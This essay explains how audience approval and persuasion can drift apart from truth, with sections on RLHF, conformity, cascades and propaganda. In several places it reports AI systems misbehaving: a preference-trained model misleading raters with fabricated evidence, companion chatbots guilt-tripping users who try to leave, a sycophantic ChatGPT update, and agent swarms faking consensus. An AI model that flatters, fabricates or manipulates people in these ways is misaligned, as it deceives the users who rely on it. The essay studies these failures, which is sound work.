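# Audience approval, persuasion and truth in public discourse

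## What approval, persuasion and truth-tracking mean

Public discourse is the open exchange of claims about matters of common concern, in speeches, newspapers, social media feeds and, increasingly, conversations with AI systems. A campaigner wants a message to win votes, a platform's owner wants it to keep people reading, a company that runs a chatbot wants it to satisfy customers, and someone who has to act on it needs it to be true. Often one message can do all of this. When it cannot, messages that please an audience or change its mind may crowd out the true ones.

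People can approve of an answer that is false, as an example from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, shows. They gave a language model (a program that has learned to write from large amounts of text) long passages, each with a two-choice question, and the model had to pick an answer and argue for it. One passage was about open-access journals, which are free to read, and the question asked what redirecting funds would do. The model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. It supported this with what looked like quotations from economic studies, with names, years and sums in the billions, which Wen and colleagues class as fabricated evidence. The person checking the reply, who had three minutes and access to the passage, approved it and commented that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

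### Four measures that can move separately

In that case the reply both pleased and convinced the checker. These effects do not always occur together, so it helps to have a separate word for each.

Approval is an audience's favourable response to a message, such as a high rating, a vote, a purchase or a like. Persuasiveness is how far a message moves belief or behaviour toward the sender's position, whether or not anyone enjoys it. Researchers usually measure it by asking people what they believe before and after the message. A rating of how convincing people find a message counts as approval. Engagement is the activity a platform can record, such as clicks, replies, shares and minutes spent. Truth-tracking is how much more often people accept true claims than false ones.

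Engagement can rise while people come to like a product less, so it is not always a sign of approval. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells to the most popular companion apps, which are chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner. In 37% of cases, the app responded with an appeal to guilt, a hint that the user was about to miss something, or a similar tactic. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies raised activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Anger and curiosity drove the increase, not enjoyment. The same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and criticize it.

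Approval can also shift with no visible change in persuasion or engagement. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy topics with one of four versions of the same chatbot. Users of the version instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the version without special instructions. Yet opinions changed about as often (in 36% of discussions, compared with 38%), and the conversations were about as long. On a separate test that repeatedly pressed the chatbot toward wrong answers, the version instructed to prioritize accuracy ended up correct 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version without special instructions. Because the ratings and accuracy scores came from different tasks, participants never knowingly chose a wrong reply over a right one. The instructions may also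 have changed the chatbot's tone, which could explain some of the difference in ratings.

People can also be persuaded without approving of the source. In the three experiments of *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, people preferred chatbots that validated their views to ones that challenged them, but the challenging chatbots still made them less certain. Validation explained how much people enjoyed the validating chatbots, while a one-sided selection of facts explained the effect on their attitudes.

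What pleases people does not always mislead them. The chatbot in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) was measurably sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with and flatter users at the expense of sound judgment, yet its advice still improved their accuracy on average on questions with objective answers. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) said they would return to a flattering chatbot. How much accuracy people lose by doing so depends on the setting.

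### Truth-tracking as a gap

Truth-tracking has a simple measure, a subtraction of two probabilities:

truth-tracking = P(accepted given true) − P(accepted given false)

The truth-tracking score is the share of true claims that people accept minus the share of false claims that they accept. A population that accepted every true claim and no false one would score 1. A score of 0 means that acceptance carries no information about truth, and a negative score means that people accept a larger share of false claims than of true ones. Statisticians who evaluate medical tests use the same quantity, called Youden's index, to compare how often a test flags sick and healthy people.

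In an invented example, a website rewrites all its articles in a warmer, more confident style, and readers mark each claim they accept. Half the claims are true both before and after the rewrite.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| False claims accepted | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Average acceptance | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Truth-tracking gap | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The rewrite raised average acceptance from 55% to 80%. Readers accepted more of the true claims but far more of the false ones, so the gap between the two acceptance rates fell from 0.30 to 0.10. The share of accepted claims that were true fell from 64% to 53%, which is only slightly better than chance. An editor who watched only the approval figures would miss this and call the rewrite a success.

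"Displacement" of truth means a fall of this kind in the gap. It can happen even when most false messages lose, and in the example true claims stay ahead throughout.

Counting false beliefs is not enough to measure truth-tracking, because a campaign that taught people to distrust everything would lower the count. If acceptance fell from 0.70 to 0.50 for true claims and from 0.40 to 0.20 for false ones, people would hold fewer false beliefs but would be no better at telling the two apart. In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) recommend a research design that measures how well people discern true content from false.

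In experiments, people can generally tell true news from false. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled results from 67 articles, with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference for a psychological experiment. They were also somewhat better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, so their errors leaned toward doubt. Because researchers picked the news items and asked participants to think about accuracy, these results probably overstate how well people tell true news from false while scrolling.

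The measure leaves out supply. If false claims become more common, people will believe more of them even though the gap has not changed. Likewise, if nine in ten of the website's claims were true, the rewrite would lower the true share of accepted claims only from 94% to 91%. The measure also needs claims that somebody can check. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49%. Some of them meant facts with sources, others expert consensus, and others a willingness to voice unpopular views. Where people disagree about what would settle a question, they have no agreed way to sort claims into true and false, so the gap has no clear value.

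### The dispute in Plato, Aristotle and Mill

Long before anyone could measure such a gap, philosophers argued about whether it survives competition for an audience's favour. In Plato's *Gorgias*, from about 380 BC, the orator Gorgias boasts that a trained speaker could beat a doctor in a contest before an assembly for the post of public physician. Socrates replies that this works only on people who do not know medicine. He calls rhetoric a kind of flattery that relates to justice as pastry-cooking relates to medicine, because it aims to please without knowing what is good. He says that if a cook and a doctor had to compete before a jury of children over who understood food, the doctor would starve.

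Aristotle took a more hopeful view in the *Rhetoric*. He held that true and just things are naturally stronger than their opposites, and that people have enough natural sense for the truth to reach it most of the time. He blamed wrong decisions by courts and assemblies on speakers who argued the better case badly, and saw this as a reason for honest people to study rhetoric. He also conceded that exact knowledge will not convince some audiences. His claim is best read as saying that truth has the advantage when both sides argue with equal skill, which experiments can test.

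John Stuart Mill thought truth's advantage over error was small, at least in the short run. In *On Liberty* (1859) he called the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat into commonplaces, although all experience refutes them. People are no more zealous for truth than for error, he wrote, and enough legal or social punishment will stop the spread of either. The advantage he granted truth was that persecutors may extinguish a true opinion many times, but over the ages people will rediscover it until it reappears in a favourable period. Rediscovery over centuries is little help to a voter who has to decide this month. Mill was writing about persecution, not flattery, but if he was right that truth has no inherent power to prevail, Aristotle's confidence needs some other support.

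### Why a proxy parts from its target

Plato's cook wins because the children judge by taste, which is a poor proxy for health. A proxy is something easy to measure that people use in place of what they care about. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The usual short form of Goodhart's law is that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure.

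Suppose that a reply's rating depends partly on whether it is correct and partly on how polished it looks. In a random sample of replies, those with higher ratings will tend to be more correct, so the rating is a fair guide to correctness. But suppose someone generates a thousand replies to each question and keeps only the top-rated one. Many of the thousand will be correct, or close enough that raters cannot see the difference, so the choice among them depends on polish. Even if nobody intends to deceive, a wrong reply with enough polish can win, and a writer who works for ratings will focus on polish if it is easier to produce than correctness.

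Votes on chatbot replies have roughly this structure. Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better reply. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, fitted a statistical model of choice to about 115,000 of these votes, with another language model scoring each reply's accuracy from 0 to 10. Accuracy mattered more than anything else they measured, but most of its value lay at the bottom of the scale. With everything else equal, a reply that scored 7 beat one that scored 3 in 73% of votes, while a perfect reply beat a 7 in only 57%. A reply one standard deviation longer won 60%. Their estimates imply that a 7 of that extra length would narrowly beat a perfect but shorter reply. Voters punish gross errors, then, and selection by votes should remove those first. Beyond that point,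 adding words pays about as well as removing the remaining mistakes. (Some of the pattern may be the scorer's own error, since a second scoring model often disagreed with it about intermediate scores.)

### How preference training works

AI companies use the same kind of vote to shape their models. After its first stage of training, a language model can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. In preference training, the developer then adjusts it toward replies that people prefer. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

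The developer first collects comparisons, in which people see two replies to one prompt and pick the better. People are too slow and expensive to judge every reply during training, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each reply a score. In the common Bradley–Terry form, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out, the difference between two scores fixes the probability that people prefer one reply to the other:

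P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

People pick A half the time when the scores are equal and about 73% of the time when A leads by one point. The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. In the ideal case, each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where β is how strongly the developer chooses to favor high scores.

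An invented case shows how the formula amplifies whatever the scores favour. The original model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and gives a wrong but polished reply 20% of the time. Raters pick the polished reply in 73% of comparisons, so its score is one point higher. With β at 1, the wrong reply's share rises to 40%. At 2 it is 65%, and at 3 it is 83%. A modest bias among the raters has made the wrong reply the usual one, though the model has learned nothing new about the subject. If the raters had preferred the correct reply by the same margin, training at β = 3 would have cut the wrong reply's share to about 1%.

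Wen and colleagues distinguish what the developer wants, such as a correct answer, from the ratings that hurried people give and the score that the reward model assigns. Each is an imperfect substitute for the one before. Ratings reward features that nobody asked the raters to judge, and the studies that *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews list length, an assertive tone and agreement with the user among them. Reward models add other distortions, and the tests in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that they favor jargon and vague statements more than people do. A developer can often notice quirks that are specific to a reward model by reading a few replies. Faults in human judgment are harder to notice because the developer may share them.

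The reply about open-access journals came from this kind of training. When Wen and colleagues trained their question-answering model against a reward model built from Arena votes, human approval rose by 9.4 percentage points but correctness hardly changed. Among questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 47% to 70%. This share is the second term of the truth-tracking gap. When they rewarded correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward rather than the training procedure. The models were small and weak by 2026 standards, and the checkers had only minutes, so the figures may not carry over to current systems.

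Something similar happened with ChatGPT, a very widely used product, as OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In April 2025 the company updated the model, then withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the launch, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

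## How widely held beliefs affect which messages people accept

People who rate a chatbot's reply, vote on a comment or share a news story judge it partly by what they already believe and partly by what other people seem to believe. This is usually sensible, because a claim that contradicts common knowledge is more often wrong than right, and wide agreement is normally some evidence that a claim is true. But these habits also protect common beliefs that are false, and can do so even among careful people who want only the truth.

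### Prior belief as a test of the source

Readers who cannot check a report can still judge it by how well it fits with what else they know. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro built a theory of media slant on this idea in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). In their model, readers do not know how accurate a newspaper is, and they think better of it when its reports match their expectations. A newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy therefore slants its reports toward what readers expect. This happens even if the owner has no political aims and readers have no wish to hear pleasant things.

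A small example contains most of the logic. A reader is 90% sure that some claim, A, is true. She comes across a new source and gives it an even chance of being perfectly reliable or no better than a coin flip. The source reports "not A". A perfectly reliable source would do this only if A were false, which she thinks has a 10% chance, while a coin-flipper would do it half the time. The probability of this report, as she sees it, was

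0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30

and reliable sources contribute only 0.05 of that. Her trust that the source is reliable falls from 0.50 to 0.05 / 0.30, or 0.17. Her belief in A falls only from 0.90 to 0.75. If the source had reported "A", her trust would have risen to 0.64.

The report that contradicted her belief persuaded her a little, but her trust in the source fell by two-thirds. She reasoned correctly and did not want A to be true, so this is not motivated reasoning (weighing evidence to favour a conclusion one wants), though the two look much alike from outside. A reader who was initially 90% sure that A was false would have trusted the source more after the same report. Two groups with different starting beliefs can therefore end up relying on different outlets even though nobody has reasoned badly.

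The reward for repeating the common view shrinks when readers later find out who was right. If our reader learns for certain that A is false, her trust in a source that reported "not A" goes to 0.67, and her trust in one that reported "A" goes to zero. Suppose the source knows that A is false and cares only about its reputation. With these numbers, honesty pays on average once the chance that she will find out exceeds about 42%. Slant should therefore be worst where the facts come in late or never, such as the long-run effects of a policy, and mildest for something like tomorrow's weather. (This calculation assumes that readers take reports at face value. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's full model readers expect some slant and discount for it, which reduces the reward without removing it.)

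Agreement among separate sources also helps. The next table adds more sources of the same uncertain quality to the example, each reporting "not A" on its own evidence.

| Separate sources reporting "not A" | Belief in A | Trust in each source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If a reader holds a belief with 90% confidence, three independent reports against it can change her mind and restore her trust in their sources. But she has to keep reading after the first report makes her distrust its source, and the sources have to be actually independent.

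### When majorities find the truth

In 1785, the French philosopher Condorcet published the best-known mathematical case for trusting wide agreement. Suppose a group votes on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, and each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, independently of the others. Then the larger the group, the more likely its majority is to be right, and in very large groups the majority is almost certain to be right. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time. But if each member is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse. When each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

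The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that real crowds fall short of this because their members share influences. Even when a secret ballot keeps voters from swaying each other, their errors tend to coincide because they have read the same newspapers, learned the same concepts or heard the same lying witness. In the extreme case, if a million people all follow one newspaper that is right 70% of the time, the group is also right 70% of the time.

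Trying to rescue the theorem by holding the shared evidence fixed and treating the remaining differences between voters as independent creates a new problem, according to the encyclopedia. The fixed evidence will be misleading on some questions, and on those most people are more likely to be wrong than right.

In an invented example, the available evidence misleads people on one question in five. Each voter is right 60% of the time on ordinary questions and 40% of the time on misleading ones. A single voter is then right 56% of the time overall, and a majority of 101 voters about 79%. Larger crowds get no higher than about 80%. This is still a strong argument for majorities, but on the misleading questions the crowd is right only 2% of the time, compared with 40% for the single voter. Large groups do better overall but are most reliably wrong on questions where a popular error exists, unless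 someone uses a method that considers more than the vote count. The encyclopedia favours a theorem of this more modest kind, in which larger groups are more reliable but never infallible.

### Cascades

Unlike Condorcet's voters, people in public discussion watch each other, and they mostly see what others have said or done rather than the evidence behind it. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed that this can lead even perfectly rational people into an informational cascade, in which a person's best choice is to copy the people before her and ignore her own evidence.

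Suppose there is a false rumour that a town's water is unsafe. Residents start out with no idea whether it is true. One after another, they post whether they believe it. Each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time and can see the earlier posts, but not the clues behind them.

Ann posts first. Her clue wrongly points to "unsafe", so she posts "unsafe". Bob can work out what her clue was. His own clue points to "safe", so the two cancel, and he tosses a coin, which comes up "unsafe". Carol's clue also points to "safe", but she knows that Ann's pointed to "unsafe" and that Bob's probably did too. Combining all this correctly gives her a 57% probability that the water is unsafe, so she posts "unsafe" against her own clue. Dan realises that Carol would have posted the same thing whatever her clue was, so he learns nothing from her post. He is in the same position she was in, and so is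 everybody after him. A thousand more people may post "unsafe" without adding any evidence to what Ann and Bob supplied.

If each clue is right with probability p, the chance that the town eventually settles on the right answer is

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

When residents post their conclusions in turn and each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, about 75% of towns settle on the correct belief. A resident who saw nobody else's post would be right 70% of the time, so seeing other people's conclusions adds only about five percentage points. If a hundred residents posted their clues instead, the majority of the clues would almost always be right. The order of the clues also matters a great deal, because two "unsafe" clues followed by two "safe" ones can produce the opposite outcome from the same clues in reverse.

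The same arithmetic may explain more serious errors. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that patients turn down good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue refused them. A prominent first speaker makes the problem worse. If Ann's clue is known to be even slightly better than everyone else's, Bob should copy her, and the whole town then relies on a single clue. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which limits this problem. Letting people express degrees of confidence, which a like button does not do, also helps, because a resident who moves from 80% to 70% reveals something about her clue.

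Cascades of this kind are easy to break, because everyone in one can work out how little evidence it rests on. A single public test of the town's water would be enough, even if it were no more accurate than one resident's clue. If the test came out "safe", the next resident with a "safe" clue would put the probability of danger at 36% and post that the water is safe. An information cascade can therefore explain a popular error that collapses quickly, but it is a poor explanation for one that survives years of published corrections.

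In laboratory versions of this game, people copy others less than they should. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments and found that the average player went against her own clue only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded two to one. Part of this apparent reluctance came from the method, which estimated the clues' accuracy from the data instead of using the figures the experimenters had given the players. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, used those figures on a largely overlapping set of about 30,700 decisions. They found that players chose correctly in 60% of the cases where they should have followed others, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%, and in 92% of the cases where they should have trusted their own clue.

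The average player in this reanalysis went against her own clue once the probability that it was wrong reached about 61%. Carol's 57% is below that, so a real Carol would more likely have posted "safe". This kind of stubbornness slightly lowers the individual's chance of being right but helps the people after her, who get to see another clue. Pure cascades are therefore probably rarer than the theory suggests. But the players in these games earned money for being right and faced no penalty for disagreeing, unlike people in most towns.

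### Social pressure and public assent

The psychologist Solomon Asch measured what people will say when disagreement is only uncomfortable. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes experiments in which groups of seven to nine male students said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one student in each group were working for Asch, and they gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. On those rounds, the 123 real subjects answered wrongly 36.8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for people judging such lines alone. About a quarter of the subjects never went along with the group, while almost 11% did so ten times or more, according to The Psychologist.

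Whether the majority was unanimous mattered more than its size. Subjects erred 3.6% of the time with one opponent, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three, but fifteen opponents caused no more errors than three. A partner who answered correctly cut errors to a quarter of their usual level. More surprisingly, a partner who was even more wrong than the majority also cut them, to 9%. Seeing that someone could disagree apparently helped people more than having support for their own answer.

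Asch also interviewed his subjects and found that their public answers did not always match their private beliefs. Some who yielded had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the majority was right. Others did not want to spoil the results. Still others went along even though they suspected that the majority were just following other people or were misled by an optical illusion. Among those who held out, some had come to believe that the majority was correct but felt obliged to report what they saw.

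Psychologists distinguish two ways that other people influence someone's answers, through the information their own answers provide about the world and through their power to reward or punish. In *Group Size and Conformity*, a meta-analysis of 125 Asch-type studies, Bond (2005) found that the effect of adding people to the majority depended on whether subjects answered publicly or privately and whether they sat face to face with the group. Bond argues that the power to reward and punish matters more in public, face-to-face settings, while information is the main influence when people answer privately.

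Asch's basic result has held up, though at a somewhat lower level. Bond and Smith, in *Culture and conformity*, reviewed 133 studies from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, ran the line task with 210 people recruited on a Swiss campus and found an error rate of 33%. Paying one Swiss franc for each correct answer lowered it to 25%. Hardly anyone made a mistake when the hired majority answered correctly, but Asch's design shows conformity only when the group is wrong.

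Franzen and Mader then asked about political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power. After the rest of the group unanimously said yes, 72% of subjects agreed, compared with 29% who said yes after a unanimous no. The average difference over five questions was 38 percentage points. This figure isn't directly comparable with the result for lines, though Franzen and Mader regard the two as close, because it combines a push toward yes in one group with a push toward no in the other, and no group answered without pressure. The subjects also answered aloud, about fairly general statements they may never have thought about, so some may have adopted the group's opinion because they had none, while others may have hidden their own.

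*The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018) reports a small study of 58 people. After discussing a local political issue for 30 to 45 minutes, 38% of participants changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who received opposing information in writing. Social pressure may not account for the whole difference, because a discussion also lets people ask questions and hear replies.

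In *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann based a theory of public opinion on people's fear of standing alone. In her theory, people watch which opinions are gaining and which are losing. Those who think they are on the losing side speak up less, so their side looks weaker than it is, and more of them fall silent. If this continues long enough, a vocal minority can appear to be the majority.

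Surveys show only a weak form of the link Noelle-Neumann predicted in her spiral of silence theory, between how much support people think their opinion has and how willing they are to express it. A meta-analysis by Glynn, Hayes and Shanahan (1997) found a correlation of about 0.05. Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski (2018) covered 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found about 0.10, which explains 1% of the variation in willingness to speak. Many of the studies asked what people would do in an imagined conversation, which may understate the fear they would feel in a real one. A small effect could also grow as each person's silence discourages others from speaking. But most people in these studies who felt outnumbered did not behave very differently from those who felt supported, so the full spiral seems to happen only under particular conditions, perhaps where speaking out is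 risky.

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people misrepresent what they want or think because of social pressure. His main examples include the communist regimes of Eastern Europe, which looked stable until they fell in 1989. Part of his explanation is that people have different thresholds for speaking out. In a group of ten citizens, for example, one might protest alone, two might protest once two others have, and the remaining seven might need three, four, five and so on up to nine. The first citizen protests and nobody follows, because everyone else needs at least two others to go first. If one of the citizens who needed two becomes slightly braver and needs only one, she joins the protest, the next citizen follows, and soon all ten are in the street, though hardly anyone's private opinion has changed. An observer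 who had counted public statements would have predicted calm up to the last day.

Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their review that beliefs held in place by punishment are usually sturdier than cascades. The two are also weakened by different kinds of information. A test showing that the water is safe can end a cascade, but it will do little for people who already know the water is safe and are afraid to say so. They need to learn that their neighbours think the same.

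*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports an experiment with young married men in Saudi Arabia. Most of the men privately supported women working outside the home, and most underestimated how many other men did. When the researchers told some of them the true level of support, without giving them any new information about women's work, the share who signed their wives up for a job-search service rose from 23% to 32%.

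### Popularity and repetition

Popularity can influence people's choices even when nobody is watching them. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) set up a website where about 14,000 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. The rest, divided among eight separate "worlds", also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Showing download counts made the hits bigger and made it harder to predict which songs would be hits. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues' summary, the popularity rankings of the different worlds had only a very low positive correlation. Quality still had some influence, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

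In a follow-up, Salganik and Watts (2008) reversed the popularity ranking that visitors saw. Many of the falsely promoted songs became more popular. Some of the best songs climbed back over time, but visitors downloaded less music overall. Choosing a song is not a matter of true or false, so these experiments concern approval. Quality would hopefully have more influence when people can check a claim.

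Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) ran a similar test over five months on about 101,000 comments on a news site where users vote comments up or down. They randomly chose about 4,000 comments to receive one fake upvote as soon as they were posted and about 1,900 to receive one fake downvote, and left the rest alone for comparison. A fake upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final score by 25% on average. A fake downvote had no lasting effect because other users corrected it. The effect of upvotes appeared for comments on politics and business but not in every category. Users apparently correct undeserved blame more readily than undeserved praise, so fake votes would be more useful for promoting a false claim than for burying a true one.

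Repetition alone can also make people more likely to accept a claim. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino (1977) had students rate the truth of 60 plausible statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for the statements that appeared in every session, whether true or false, and did not change for the others. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth.

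Knowing the facts only partly protects people from the effect of repetition. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made statements seem truer even when they contradicted facts the participants knew. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) found that one earlier exposure made false news headlines seem more accurate, although repetition had no such effect on a statement as absurd as "The earth is a perfect square". Thinking about accuracy when first seeing a statement seems to help. When Brashier and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge at first sight whether statements were true, repetition no longer affected their later judgments, provided that they knew the relevant facts.

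Repetition raises acceptance of true claims as well as false ones, so it does not necessarily shrink the gap between the two acceptance rates. If a town hears every true and every false claim equally often, its people may become more credulous without getting worse at telling them apart. They get worse at it when they hear the false claims more often, which can easily happen because repeating a claim takes little effort.

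### Simulated consensus by AI agents

Creating a false impression of consensus used to require hired people, as in Asch's laboratory, or crude automated accounts. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, could now do this. They argue that a swarm, a large number of agents working together, could enter online communities, imitate how members talk and fabricate a consensus. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) discuss the risks for democracy and development in Africa.

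The 2025 warning is a forecast, and it states that the eventual impact is not predetermined. Some of what it depends on has already happened. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer (2023) identified a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts. They found it because some accounts had mistakenly posted the chatbot's refusals. So automated crowds exist, and those that don't post such refusals are harder to count. The experiments with hired majorities, fake votes and false download counts show that a fabricated consensus can change what people say, click on and download.

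Those experiments do not establish that swarms will change what a population believes. The fake signals came from people or from numbers on a screen, the stakes were low, and the researchers mostly recorded public responses. A better test would show one group a claim from a single account and another group the same claim, with the same arguments, from fifty seemingly unconnected accounts, then ask both groups privately, weeks later, what they think. Asch's results also give some reason to doubt that a swarm could easily shut down a discussion, because a single dissenter removed most of the majority's influence, and real communities tend to have a few dissenters.

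The reader who was 90% sure of A lowered her confidence to 25% after three sources that she took to be separate reported "not A". If the three accounts were all repeating one source, she should have lowered it only to 75%. A swarm that succeeded in passing off one source as three would therefore reduce her confidence by an extra 50 percentage points.

She can protect herself by being suspicious, but she will then discount honest witnesses too. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that any three agreeing accounts come from one source. Three reports against A then lower her belief in it only to 67%. That is a sensible precaution against a swarm, but if the reports come from three honest witnesses and A is false, she will go on believing it.

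## How messages gain acceptance by satisfying psychological needs

The reader who doubted an unfamiliar source and the residents who copied one another's posts wanted to be right, while some of Asch's subjects wanted to avoid standing out. People may also accept a message because they would like to believe it. A man who has lost his job may accept that foreigners took it because that is easier to hear than that his trade is dying, even if he has no settled view of the matter and nobody is watching him.

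Writers on propaganda have often said that messages gain acceptance by satisfying "irrational needs". The needs they usually list are belonging to a group, self-esteem, certainty, a feeling of control, and an outlet for anger. The label is poor, since wanting friends or self-respect is reasonable. These writers objected to people meeting such needs by adopting beliefs without much regard for the evidence.

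Williams (2022), in *The marketplace of rationalizations*, points out that a person's beliefs affect how she feels and how other people treat her, and that these effects do not reliably depend on whether the beliefs are accurate. In a village where everyone believes the founder was a saint, a villager who studies the records and concludes that he was a swindler learns a truth she has no use for and may lose her friends. Philosophers would call her neighbours' belief epistemically irrational, because it conflicts with the evidence, but practically rational, because it gets them what they want. Cushman (2019), in *Rationalization is rational*, defends even the practice of acting first and inventing reasons afterwards. He argues that habits and instincts often contain useful information, and that inventing a reason may be how people extract it. For example, someone who always avoids a certain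 street and then decides that it must be dangerous could well be right.

### Early accounts of propaganda

The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm gave an early account of this kind in *Escape from Freedom* (1941), written after leaving Nazi Germany. He argued that the end of medieval society freed Europeans from their fixed places in guild, church and village but left many of them isolated and powerless. People who could not bear this might submit to a strong leader, turn destructive, or conform so completely that they no longer felt separate from others. He thought Nazism appealed above all to lower-middle-class people who had lost their savings and status, because it offered them a leader to obey and weaker people to dominate.

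Fromm relied mostly on historical interpretation, including readings of Luther, Calvin and Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. He had also directed a survey of German workers, begun in 1929, but its roughly 1,100 replies could not show whether Nazi voters felt more isolated than other people. Richard Hamilton's *Who Voted for Hitler?* (1982) examined votes by district and found that in large cities the Nazi share was generally highest in the wealthiest areas. This fits badly with Fromm's emphasis on the lower middle class, although district totals do not show how individual voters felt.

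For *Prophets of Deceit* (1949), Leo Löwenthal and Norbert Guterman read the speeches and pamphlets of American antisemitic and pro-fascist agitators and found 21 recurring themes. In their account, listeners already felt a vague discontent made up of distrust, anxiety and a sense of exclusion. The agitator supplied an enemy instead of tracing the discontent to a cause and proposing a remedy, as a reformer would. Löwenthal and Guterman compared the discontent to an itch. A doctor would tell the patient not to scratch, but the agitator encourages scratching, which brings relief and makes the itch worse.

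The philosopher Theodor Adorno drew on this research in *Freudian Theory and the Pattern of Fascist Propaganda* (1951). He argued that followers see in the leader an enlarged picture of themselves, so the leader has to seem both all-powerful and ordinary. Merely belonging to the group also lets them feel superior to everyone outside it. Adorno thought the agitators used such similar tricks because they had learned by trial and error which ones worked. He may be right, but they could also have sounded alike because they copied one another.

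None of this work measured how the speeches affected listeners. Adorno and his colleagues did question about 2,000 Americans for *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), but they worded their best-known scale so that agreeing with a statement always counted as authoritarian. People who tend to agree with statements regardless of their content therefore scored high.

The social psychologist Daniel Katz brought the idea closer to a testable theory. In *The Functional Approach to the Study of Attitudes* (1960), he listed four functions an attitude can serve for its holder: bringing rewards, protecting her from unpleasant truths about herself, expressing her values, and making the world easier to understand. On his account, an argument would change an attitude only if it addressed the function that attitude served. Facts about a minority, for example, would do little to reduce a prejudice that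 protects someone's self-esteem. In experiments in the 1950s, Katz and his colleagues found that explaining how prejudice works as a psychological defence reduced students' prejudice more than plain information did.

It is hard to tell which need an attitude serves without looking at which message worked. If an analyst concludes that an audience needed self-esteem only because a speech about national greatness succeeded, the theory has explained nothing. Mark Snyder and Kenneth DeBono (1985) avoided this problem by using a questionnaire, before showing any advertisements, to identify people who pay close attention to the impression they make. These people preferred advertisements about a product's image, while others preferred ones about its quality. Messages fitted to a need can therefore win approval, but liking a whisky advertisement is quite different from believing a false political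 claim.

### Motivated reasoning

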